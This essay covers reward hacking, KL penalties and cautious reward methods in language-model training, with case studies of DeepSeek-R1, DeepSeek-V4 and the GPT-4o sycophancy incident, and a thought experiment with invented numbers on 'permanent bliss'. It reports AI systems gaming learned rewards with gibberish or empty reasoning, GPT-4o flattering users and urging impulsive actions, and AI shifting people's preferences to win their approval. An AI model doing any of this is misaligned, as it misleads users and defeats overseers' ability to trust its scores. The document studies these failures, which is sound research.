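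Training with a rule-based reward requires problems whose answers a program can check. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and removed those whose answers a program could not reliably check, including proofs, which left 501,000. It then kept the 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team reworded questions so that every answer was a whole number. If a solution had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, for example, the new question asked for *a* + *b* + *c*. Nobody knows how to reword a question about what people want from their lives so that a program can check the answer.

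A rule also gives no credit for qualities it does not measure. Mistral and DeepSeek both found that models mixed languages in their reasoning when trained to get correct answers, and both added a reward for keeping to one language. When DeepSeek tested this on a smaller model, language consistency gradually declined without the extra reward and stayed stable with it, though coding performance was slightly worse with the reward. Other unmeasured qualities may be harder to notice and count than mixed languages.

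### Why some recipes drop the KL penalty

*DAPO*, *Magistral* and *UloRL* (2025) all describe training without a KL penalty, with *UloRL* following *DAPO* on this point. *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua, argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. Mistral's *Magistral* agrees and adds that the penalty requires a second copy of the model, which it considers not worth the extra computation.

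The first reason is weak by itself, because if the reward might be wrong, a policy that moves far despite the penalty is a reason to strengthen the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that when the reward is learned, the penalty helps keep the policy near responses that the reward model can score accurately. A rule-based verifier does not become less accurate as the policy moves, so the penalty is less necessary. This argument does not support dropping the penalty when the reward is learned from preferences.

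The experimental support is also thin. *DAPO* shows the AIME score rising from 30 to 50 as the team adds five techniques one at a time, but removing the KL penalty is not one of the five. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. The researchers suspect that the collapse is related to their task, reasoning about space from visual input. They also found that their model could exploit simple reward rules. It sometimes earned the formatting reward while leaving its reasoning blank, and when they added a length reward, some responses merely repeated the formatting marks.

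Training without a KL penalty still limits how quickly the policy changes. The training algorithms compare the policy with a recent version of itself and remove the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. The usual limit is 20%, which *DAPO* raises to 28% so that rare tokens can become common more quickly. At 28% a round, a token could go from a probability of 1% to 90% in 19 rounds. *Magistral* uses a similar limit to let the model explore "rare but potentially insightful reasoning steps". Trying unusual steps carries little risk when a program checks every answer, but with a learned reward, the same freedom would help the policy find responses that the reward model overrates.

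### Penalties that are weaker than they look

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 when it trained R1-Zero, a model that learned only from rule-based rewards. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model, so training used 26 reference policies over 10,400 steps.

Replacing the reference weakens the penalty considerably. Suppose that training reaches the KL-regularized optimum before each replacement, so that each stage multiplies every response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. After *k* stages,

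$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the policy that a single stage would produce with β divided by *k*. In the earlier example of three responses, a β of 4 held the bizarre response to 0.01%. Four stages at that setting would raise it to 99.7%, as if β had been 1 from the start. Real training need not reach the optimum at each stage, but a moving reference limits how fast the policy changes and sets no fixed limit on how far it goes.

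The way engineers code the penalty can weaken it too, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains. A program can estimate the KL divergence by averaging $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over sampled responses, and the estimate is correct on average. Training then needs its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model. If the program differentiates the estimate while treating the samples as fixed, the reference policy drops out, because it does not depend on the model's current settings. The average gradient is then

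$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The penalty appears in the code but, on average, does not pull the model towards the reference at all.

A second common estimate, which *DeepSeek-R1* gives in its training objective, has a different flaw. Differentiating it in the same way trains the model to reduce $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which swaps the two policies. Suppose a response's probability rises to 10% and the other responses shrink in proportion. If the response had a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, the intended divergence is 1.06 nats and the swapped one is 0.11. If it had a probability of one in a trillion, the intended divergence is 2.44 nats, but the swapped one is still 0.11. The swapped penalty mainly discourages the model from abandoning old behaviour and hardly depends on how unusual the new behaviour is. A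 KL term in a published recipe is therefore not enough to show that training restrained novel responses in the way the theory describes.

### DeepSeek-R1 and preference rewards

For reasoning problems, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. It still needed them for general conversation, where no rule can determine whether an answer is helpful. It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Another DeepSeek language model had judged the helpfulness pairs, so that reward reflected human preferences only indirectly.

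The last stage of R1's training ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps may lead to reward hacking, in which the model scores highly by exploiting flaws in the reward. It gives the example of a training run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a series of programming contests, fell. This resembles the overoptimization curves from experiments with gold models, except that the second measure comes from contest problems with real tests. However, the fall shows that the model got worse at programming, which doesn't necessarily mean that people liked its conversation less. One curve is also weak evidence for choosing 400 steps.

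The short exposure may still have had a large effect. Over the whole last stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two tests of open-ended answers, while its mathematics and coding scores improved only slightly. Training at that stage also included other rewards, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the preference rewards. Both tests were judged by a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, so the scores don't measure how much people preferred the result.

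Stopping early is a crude form of caution. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early in their experiments. DeepSeek's cut-off similarly limits how far the policy can move to increase the learned reward, regardless of how much evidence supports the score of any particular response. DeepSeek calls longer training of this kind an open challenge for tasks such as writing, which lack a reliable reward.

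Smaller experiments support DeepSeek's distrust of learned rewards. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports training models on mathematics with several kinds of verifier. After about 450 rounds, the reward from a specially trained verifier began to diverge from GPT-4o's judgements, because the model had learned to win approval with a single symbol or gibberish. A rule-based verifier remained in close agreement with GPT-4o. Every problem had a checkable answer, so the failure came from using a learned verifier rather than from the subject matter.

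Keeping the KL penalty may not solve the problem either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter learned judge, on tasks without checkable answers. They tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a larger judge, all five policies exploited the reward in similar ways. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but it would also have held back useful changes.

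### DeepSeek-V4's judge and teachers

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different approach for a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also judges the responses, reasoning about each one using a written rubric. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

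A judge that reasons could notice that a situation is new, while a reward model trained only to output a number may not. But the judge and the policy are the same network, so they may share mistakes about what people want. The description of this training does not include an ensemble of reward models, a penalty for uncertain scores, or a measurement of how the judge handles unfamiliar cases.

DeepSeek-V4 does use a KL divergence to combine specialist models into one. DeepSeek first trains separate models for mathematics, coding and other subjects, then trains a single student to minimize

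$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is one of more than ten teachers and $w_i$ is its weight. This keeps the student close to its teachers, but reinforcement learning has already shaped those teachers. If one of them has learned to exploit its reward, the student can learn the same habit with no penalty.

Combining teachers in this way can have the side effect of making the student more cautious. If the weights add up to 1 and all the teachers apply to the same prompt, the best student gives each response a probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. With two equally weighted teachers, a response that one gives 10% and the other 0.001% ends up at about 0.1%, while an ordinary average would be 5%. The teacher that gives the lower probability counts for more, somewhat like the lowest score in an ensemble. However, DeepSeek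 intends the student to follow the teacher relevant to each task, so this may have little effect in practice.

### GPT-4o and momentary approval

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

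An added reward can change which answers training favours without altering the main reward. Suppose a candid answer earns 2 points from the main reward and 1 from user ratings, while a flattering answer earns 1 and 3. If the ratings have weight *w*, the candid answer totals 2 + *w* and the flattering one 1 + 3*w*. Training favours the flattering answer once *w* exceeds 0.5, even though the main reward for the candid answer is still higher.

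GPT-4o's training favored momentary approval over what users wanted from the model, and wireheading humans would be a far more extreme version of the same error. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked a response just after reading it, not whether the advice was sound or whether the person would be glad of it a month later. In its first statement on the problem, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

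Some users may really have wanted a more agreeable assistant. The small group who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI judged the update partly by its own written standard, which discourages sycophancy. But people who use a chatbot for personal advice generally want the advice to be good, and they cannot tell whether it is from a few pleasant exchanges.

More caution where data were sparse might not have helped, because users rate ordinary conversations and the data on flattery were probably plentiful. The error was treating approval as what people want, and an ensemble of reward models trained on the same ratings would probably have made the same error. A stricter limit on how far the model could move from its previous version might have slowed the change, since it would have applied even where the reward model's uncertainty was low. OpenAI has not said whether the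 training used such a limit.

The evidence about the cause is incomplete. OpenAI combined changes that had each looked beneficial when tested individually. It calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report results for a version of the update that left out only the ratings. It also says that users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it released the update because its other tests and the trial users' reactions were positive. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI never promised to stop using binary user feedback as a reward. Most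 of the promised changes concern what happens after training, so the learned reward itself could remain just as incautious.

OpenAI could correct the mistake because it was reversible and people outside the model's influence could still judge it. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. No deployed language model is known to have faced a choice like permanent bliss, which might be impossible to reverse and might leave no one outside the model's influence to judge it.

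## A thought experiment: each method applied to permanent bliss

Once we supply numbers, the formulas in the earlier sections determine whether permanent bliss is ruled out. The numbers here are invented, so they aren't evidence of how good bliss would be or how a real reward model would score it, but they show which assumptions change the decision.

Suppose that life as it is scores 0 a year, and that five reward models score a year of bliss at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4. Fifty years of bliss represents permanent bliss here, because the total score for an endless state would be infinite.

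### Whether bliss would look uncertain

The scores of 4 to 16 are based on the assumption that reward models would disagree about bliss, but this depends on which features they use. Models that rely mainly on reported happiness may all extend the same trend and give bliss similarly high scores. If the features also include autonomy, achievement or how long a state lasts, and the models still represent them after training, permanent bliss is a new combination of features, so the models may disagree about it or a distance measure may flag it.

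Several reward models can also agree because they have all learned the same mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the fact that people often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. A reward model trained on that choice may learn that eating vegetables is good in itself.

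Their main example has an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal with a large reward. The agent can stay on the stepping stone as long as it likes, but the goal always returns it to the ordinary state, which takes a long time to leave. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the ordinary state at each step. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a step. Now suppose a learned reward gives the stepping stone 5 points, because people were always glad to reach it. Under the learned reward, the cycle earns about 1.03 a step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5, so the agent stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 a step.

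Marklund and colleagues point to a real case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top, because the learned reward was high near the goal.

Marklund and colleagues do not apply this to happiness, but the same error could arise there. People may value happiness partly because it helps them work, make friends and recover from setbacks. If so, part of the score that a reward model gives happiness really belongs to what usually follows it. The error does little harm in ordinary life, where happy periods end and people go on to those other things. Permanent bliss never leads to them, so the AI would be keeping people in a state that scored well partly because of benefits that never arrive. If people value happiness only for its own sake, this error does not arise.

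More data would not remove the mistake. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps according to where each leads, but training treats those choices as based on immediate reward, the learned reward ranks states by their future prospects. With enough data, any model that can fit the choices learns this same ranking. An ensemble of such models would therefore agree, and an uncertainty penalty would subtract almost nothing.

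A reward model built from a language model has no data from anyone living in permanent bliss, but its training text probably includes many descriptions of similar states, from Homer's lotus-eaters to the drug soma in *Brave New World*. A description of bliss is therefore familiar text, so a method that measures how unusual the text is may not flag it, and models pretrained on the same books may give it similar scores.

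Those scores would reflect what writers have thought about bliss. Much of the fiction is hostile, sometimes for reasons that need not apply to bliss in general. In *Brave New World*, for example, the government uses soma to keep people docile. If five models reflected this hostility and scored a year of bliss at about −5, the AI would refuse it under every rule below except those that limit only how far behaviour can change. It would refuse because the models' best estimate was negative, not because of caution. The refusal could be right, but it would depend on the opinions of people who had no more experience of such bliss than the models' other sources had.

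### Approval given after the change

An AI could try to get better evidence by putting people into bliss and asking them. Everitt and Hutter's hedonium example shows why their answers might be worthless. But a system can count such answers as evidence without anyone intending it to, because current methods mostly treat preferences as fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two ways they do this. Developers may adopt a permanent set of values as the target, or a personalized assistant may aim to satisfy the user's current preferences. Neither approach accounts for preferences that the AI itself has changed.

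Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this. At each time *t* the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action $a_t$ can change both. The same event may therefore get a different rating depending on which version of the person judges it, and developers must decide whose rating to use. Three of the possible objectives are

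$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The first uses the person's rating at each moment, the second uses the final person's rating of everything that happened, and the third uses the original person's rating of the same events. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement resemble the first. The usual method of training language models on human feedback resembles the second, because annotators judge a response after reading it.

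In their example, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100. An AI that maximizes real-time ratings over more than two steps therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Permanent bliss has the same structure. Suppose a person rates a year of bliss at −20 before entering it and at +10 once in it, and always rates ordinary life at 0. The original person rates the first year because the choice comes before the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table applies each one to 50 years of bliss.

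| Rating that counts | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | 470 | Accept |
| The final person's | 500 | Accept |
| The original person's | −1,000 | Refuse |
| The one the person would have had without the AI | −1,000 | Refuse |
| The person's at each moment, if the AI may not change their views | None, because bliss changes them | Refuse |
| The person's at the first step only | −20 | Refuse |
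| One version that the designer trusts | −1,000 or 500 | Depends on the version |
| Every version's, each compared with inaction | −1,000 and 500 | Refuse |

The fourth row assumes that the person's view would have stayed the same if the AI had done nothing.

With real-time ratings, the AI would accept permanent bliss because it is permanent. The person's objection counts only in the first year, and their approval counts every year after that. Three years of bliss would total 0 and four would total 10. If the original person had rated the first year at −1,000, the AI would still accept any period longer than 101 years. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible reward functions, where one action predictably and irreversibly switches the person from the first to the second. If the average rating available after the change exceeds the best average available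 without it, then over a long enough period the AI does best by making the change, however strongly the original person objects.

Using the original person's ratings avoids this problem only if training starts before the change. If a developer learned the reward from people already in bliss, the AI would keep them there, even if someone later came out of it and objected. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in and note that periodic retraining might not help, because people in the altered state may ask to stay.

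The last method in the table is the most cautious. Carroll and colleagues propose that every version of the person that the AI could bring about must rate the AI's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. Bliss fails this test because the original person rates it at −20. They acknowledge that inaction may often be the only behaviour that passes. A treatment that someone resents beforehand and is grateful for afterwards would fail in the same way, even if most people thought it plainly good.

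The numbers don't determine which version of the person to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the AI's influence look desirable. Ratings of −20 before and +10 afterwards might describe a person the AI has drugged, or a severely depressed person who refuses help but is glad to have received it once well. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) draws a similar distinction between legitimate changes of preference, which an AI should take into account, and illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It also reports that it is hard to tell why an individual's moral preferences changed, even with repeated choices from the same people over time.

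In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) criticize the rule that every version must agree, because it would often recommend doing nothing. They accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on how. One limit, reflective endorsement, concerns how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events, judged from their final state of mind. Someone in permanent bliss would presumably not be dissatisfied. Another limit concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Bliss might pass that too, because a person who no longer pursues anything may feel no conflict. Kanwal and Tran also want protection against manipulation, and that protection would have to exclude an unwanted form of bliss.

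A more radical solution is to prevent the AI from affecting what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker earns 10 points and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable. An AI that can ask people about bliss either before or after inducing it can likewise choose the answer by choosing when to ask.

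A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward it expects to learn, but the agent may still gain by manipulating such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. The two reward functions, one for a white win and one for a black win, are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent gains by swapping because losing on purpose is easier than winning. A stricter condition, uninfluenceability, requires the reward to depend only on facts outside the agent's control, which the agent can learn by asking questions but cannot change.

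Armstrong and colleagues describe a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable by using counterfactuals. To evaluate permanent bliss, the AI might estimate what people would have said about it if the AI had never acted. The AI can't manipulate that answer, but it comes from people who have never been in bliss, so the AI again relies on uninformed opinions.

### Penalties for disagreement

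The rest of the calculations use reward models trained on judgements people made before any change. For one year of bliss, the models' scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. Two common penalties are to subtract two standard deviations, which leaves 10 − 8 = 2, or half the variance, which leaves 10 − 0.5 × 16 = 2. The result is above 0 either way, so the AI accepts a year of bliss.

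For two years the result depends on whether the models' errors are the same each year. The main unknown about bliss is whether people would want to live like that, and the answer probably doesn't change from one year to the next. A model that overrates the first year by 4 points then overrates the second by 4 as well. The mean for two years is 20, the standard deviation is 8 and the variance is 64. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 4, but subtracting half the variance leaves −12, so the AI now refuses. For *T* years,

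$$\text{mean} - 2\ \text{deviations} = 10T - 8T = 2T, \qquad \text{mean} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{variance} = 10T - 8T^2$$

The second formula is positive only up to one and a quarter years. For 50 years it gives −19,500.

The refusal depends on details that designers might not think of as moral choices. If each year had a separate unknown, the variance would grow to only 16*T*. Subtracting half of that from the mean of 10*T* would leave 2*T*, so the AI would accept. It would also accept if the planner subtracted the penalty from each year's score before adding up the years. The effect of the 0.5 weight also depends on the units of reward. If developers doubled every score, a single year of bliss would have a mean of 20 and a variance of 64, and the AI would refuse even that. Subtracting standard deviations avoids this problem, because the standard deviation doubles along with the mean.

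A reward model for text may not add up reward over years. It gives a proposal for permanent bliss a single score, which might be close to its score for a year of bliss. The penalty for disagreement would then depend on how long the bliss lasts only through what the model had learned about permanence.

The variance penalty also assumes a normal distribution, which Hahami and colleagues' exact formula, $-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, doesn't require. With β at 1, which matches a penalty weight of 0.5, the exact formula gives quite different results from the variance penalty for the five scores.

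| Rule | 1 year | 2 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus two deviations | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | −12 | −19,500 |
| Exact formula, β = 1 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 201.6 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 4 | 8 | 200 |

All five models score bliss above ordinary life, so the exact formula and the lowest score both favour it for any length of time. The variance penalty rules it out because of the normal distribution's low tail. With these numbers, the imaginary adversary behind the formula shifts the distribution down by four standard deviations for one year, eight for two years and 200 for 50 years. Nobody has evidence about how likely such extreme values are, so the rejection comes almost entirely from assuming a normal distribution.

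The opposite failure occurs when the models share an error and therefore hardly disagree. If the mean is still 10 but the standard deviation is only 0.5, subtracting two deviations leaves 9 and subtracting half the variance leaves 9.9. The lowest of the five scores can't be below 9. The AI therefore accepts permanent bliss with confidence, whatever its true value.

Under a variance penalty, even this small disagreement is enough to rule out permanent bliss. The score for *T* years is $10T - T^2/8$, which peaks at 40 years and falls to 0 at 80. An AI using this rule would accept bliss for a person with 50 years to live and refuse it for someone with 100, though it has the same information about both. If the uncertainty is the same every year, any disagreement at all leads to refusal over a long enough period. This would block a mistaken plan that lasted long enough, but also any equally long-lasting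 improvement that was not completely certain.

Better evidence could in principle overcome the penalty. To accept 50 years of bliss, the AI would need the yearly variance to fall from 16 to below 0.4, which takes 40 times as much data if the variance shrinks in proportion to the amount of data. But if the models disagree about permanence, the data would also have to cover permanence.

### One bad hypothesis

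Under every model so far, bliss has been worth more than ordinary life. Suppose the AI also considers a hypothesis on which a year of bliss is worth −20. This hypothesis might be that the objections people raise beforehand are correct. It could also come from the lack of data. No training option was permanent, so inverse reward design leaves every weight on permanence as plausible as it was at the start. If the designers allow permanence to add or subtract up to 30 points a year, the lowest value for a year of bliss is 10 − 30 = −20.

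Worst-case planning then rejects bliss. Ordinary life is the reference point and scores 0 on every hypothesis, so the planner keeps it unless bliss scores above 0 on all of them. The other rules account for the probability of the bad hypothesis. The next table divides the remaining probability equally among the five original scores.

| Rule, for one year | No bad hypothesis | One in a million | 1% |
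|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Mean minus two deviations | 2 | 2 | −0.25 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 2 | −2.7 |
| Exact formula, β = 1 | 5.6 | −6.2 | −15.4 |
| Lowest value | 4 | −20 | −20 |

If the bad hypothesis has a probability of 1%, every cautious rule rejects a year of bliss, though subtracting two deviations only barely does. At one in a million, the two simpler penalties no longer reject it, but the exact formula still gives the bad hypothesis enough weight to do so. The exact formula breaks even at about two in a billion. A reasonable person might well refuse an irreversible change because of a 1% chance of disaster, but refusing a year of something good because of a two-in-a-billion chance is much harder to defend, unless people could not leave when the year ended.

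Permanence makes the exact formula stricter still. Multiplying every reward by *T* has the same effect on the decision as dividing β by *T*, since

$$-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-Tr/\beta}\right] = T\left(-\frac{\beta}{T}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/(\beta/T)}\right]\right)$$

As *T* grows, the effective β approaches zero and the formula becomes worst-case planning. An AI that gives unlikely hypotheses sensible weight when its plan covers an afternoon may therefore plan only for the worst one when its plan has no end.

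In worst-case planning, duration makes no difference if a year's value stays the same on each hypothesis, because multiplying −20 by 50 leaves it negative. It matters more which hypotheses the planner considers, and planners usually draw a sample. If the bad hypothesis has a probability of 1%, a sample of 10 reward functions includes it about 10% of the time and a sample of 100 about 63% of the time. Two copies of the same AI could therefore reach opposite decisions about bliss because they drew different samples. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids this randomness by including models in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold. It would leave out the bad hypothesis with a threshold of 95% and include it with a threshold of 99.5%.

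Duration can matter if the value of bliss changes from year to year. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the minimum across hypotheses either for a whole plan or separately for each step. Suppose that on one hypothesis the first year of bliss is worth −5, because people need time to adjust, and the second is worth 10. On another, the first year is worth 10 and the second −5, because people come to miss having aims. The two years total 5 on both hypotheses, so an AI that takes the minimum over the whole plan accepts. Taking the minimum for each year gives −5 twice, for a total of −10, so the AI refuses. Over 50 years, this second rule counts every year that is bad on any hypothesis, even if no single hypothesis makes more than a few years bad.

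Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning leads more directly to rejecting permanent bliss. No record contains anyone in permanent bliss, so the method doesn't start with five informative guesses. The proofs assign such states a value at or near the lowest allowed, so the method selects ordinary life as long as its score is higher. The result could differ only if there were data on some features of bliss, such as intense happiness, and we assumed that permanence adds nothing important.

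A distance penalty may be too small to matter. Miao and colleagues subtracted a tenth of the distance from the reward. With that weight and these invented scores, bliss would have to be more than 100 units from ordinary responses to lose its 10-point advantage. The idle but happy life in the earlier two-feature example was only 8.9 units away, and bliss at that distance would still score about 9.1. A fixed cut-off like MOReL's would reject bliss whatever its score, if the measure used reflected how unusual bliss was.

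### The cost of departing from a reference policy

A KL penalty doesn't use the spread of the five scores. It depends on their mean and on how likely the reference policy is to choose bliss. Suppose that probability is one in a million and the AI is choosing between bliss and ordinary life. If bliss brings a gain of *G*, the optimal policy chooses it with odds of

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{bliss})}{\pi^*(\text{ordinary life})} \approx 10^{-6}\,e^{G/\beta}$$

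For one year, *G* is 10. If β is 1, the odds are 0.022 and the AI chooses bliss about 2% of the time. Halving β, which engineers usually set by trial and error, raises the odds to 485, and the AI then chooses bliss 99.8% of the time.

Two years of bliss at β = 1 have the same effect, because the gain doubles to 20. If the AI makes the choice once and the bliss then continues by itself, the penalty does not double and never exceeds 13.8β, however long the bliss lasts. To keep the chance of choosing 50 years of bliss at 2%, developers would have to raise β to 50. An ordinary improvement worth 2 points would then become only 4% more likely relative to its alternatives, and the AI would learn almost nothing.

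A lower reference probability would prevent only relatively short periods of bliss. At β = 1, each further millionfold reduction adds 13.8 to the penalty, which is equivalent to about 1.4 years of bliss. Even if the reference policy chose bliss with a probability of 10<sup>−60</sup>, bliss would still be a near certainty if it lasted much longer than 14 years.

The result changes if keeping people in bliss requires a new unusual action each year. If the reference policy would take each such action only one time in a million, the AI is penalized every time. At β = 1, it would continue for two years in a row only about 0.05% of the time. This case seems less likely, because a reference policy that imitates people would probably predict that carers keep looking after patients who are already in bliss, just as the model in Cohen and colleagues' experiment predicted more silence once silence had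 begun.

Permanence has very different effects under other ways of limiting departures. With a chi-squared penalty of weight 1, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a probability of about $(1 + 5T) \times 10^{-6}$ for *T* years of bliss, so 50 years of bliss is about 42 times as likely as one year. Permanence makes no difference to a quantilizer, because the size of the gain doesn't affect its choice once bliss is in the top fraction.

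| Limit on departures | 1 year | 2 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 2.2% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 99.8% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Chi-squared penalty, weight 1 | 0.0006% | 0.0011% | 0.025% |
| 1% quantilizer | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% |

Developers can combine a KL penalty with a cautious score, but permanence affects the two in opposite ways. In the formula for the odds, multiplying the gain by *T* also has the same effect as dividing β by *T*. A smaller β makes the AI more pessimistic in the reward formula, but freer to depart from familiar behaviour in the policy formula. For a permanent state, the KL penalty therefore has almost no effect, and the decision depends on whether the cautious score is above or below 0. If the AI subtracts half the variance, 50 years of bliss scores −19,500 and the AI practically never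 chooses it. If the AI subtracts two deviations instead, the score is 100 and it practically always chooses bliss.

### Verdicts by method

The table below assumes 50 years of bliss and the numbers above. The five scores are the only hypotheses unless a row mentions another.

| Method | Verdict | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the reward models | Accept | The average score is right about an unfamiliar state |
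| Mean minus two deviations | Accept | The chance that bliss is worth −20 a year is below about 0.9% |
| Mean minus half the variance, subtracted from the total | Refuse | One unknown affects every year, and it follows a normal distribution |
| Mean minus half the variance, subtracted each year | Accept | The planner adds up the years after applying the penalty |
| Either penalty, when the models share an error | Accept | Agreement among the models means that they are right |
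| Exact formula with β = 1 | Accept | No hypothesis rates bliss below ordinary life |
| Inverse reward design with worst-case planning | Refuse | The sample includes a reward function on which bliss is bad |
| Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning | Refuse | A state with no data gets the lowest value allowed |
| Distance penalty with a weight of 0.1 | Accept | Bliss is less than 100 units from familiar responses |
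| KL penalty with β = 1 | Accept | The AI pays once for a gain that lasts, and the reference probability is above zero |
| 1% quantilizer | Almost always refuse | People would choose bliss only one time in a million |
| Approval given after the change | Accept | The changed person's rating counts |
| Agreement from every version of the person | Refuse | The original person's objection counts as a veto |

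## Arguments over whether refusing bliss would be a mistake

A cautious AI that refused to give people permanent bliss would be making a mistake if bliss were better for them than their ordinary lives. The calculations above can't show whether it is better, because they start from invented scores. Defenders of caution argue that an AI should distrust its own high estimate of an unfamiliar state, especially one that nobody can leave. Critics reply that leaving people as they are is also a choice and can be a bad one.

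### The case for caution

In *Breaking the Optimizer's Curse*, Roger Dearnaley argues that an AI should not simply choose the option with the highest average score, because it has probably overrated that option. This statistical problem, described in the first section, is the optimizer's curse. Dearnaley expects an AI that maximizes the average to choose one overrated option after another, discovering each mistake only after acting on it. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* applies the optimizer's curse to a learned stand-in for human values.

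Dearnaley's example has two actions. Action A reliably earns 1 point. Action B will probably earn 10,000,002 points but has about a 1% chance of losing a billion. Dearnaley puts B's average at about 2, which makes it look better than A. That is right if the chance of disaster is 1 in 101, but if it is 1 in 100, the average is about −100,000. Nobody could estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so the average is useless as a guide. Dearnaley would take A and look for a safe way to learn more about B.

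His rule is a lower confidence bound, as in offline reinforcement learning. With 500,000 possible goals, he would score each goal at the value the AI is 99.9999% sure it will exceed. The AI would also consider many theories of what people want, including unlikely ones, and would in effect reject any plan that is unacceptable under a theory that remains plausible. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that approximation, estimation and optimization errors make a system deviate from its intended objective however well developers specify it. If so, writing a better objective would not remove the need for caution.

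A reply in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* points out that the curse leaves optimizers with less than they expected, but no worse off than people who don't optimize. The highest-scoring option can still be much better than a typical one, as in the case Kwa and colleagues describe where errors have light tails. The reply is weaker if errors have heavy tails or if one bad choice rules out all later ones.

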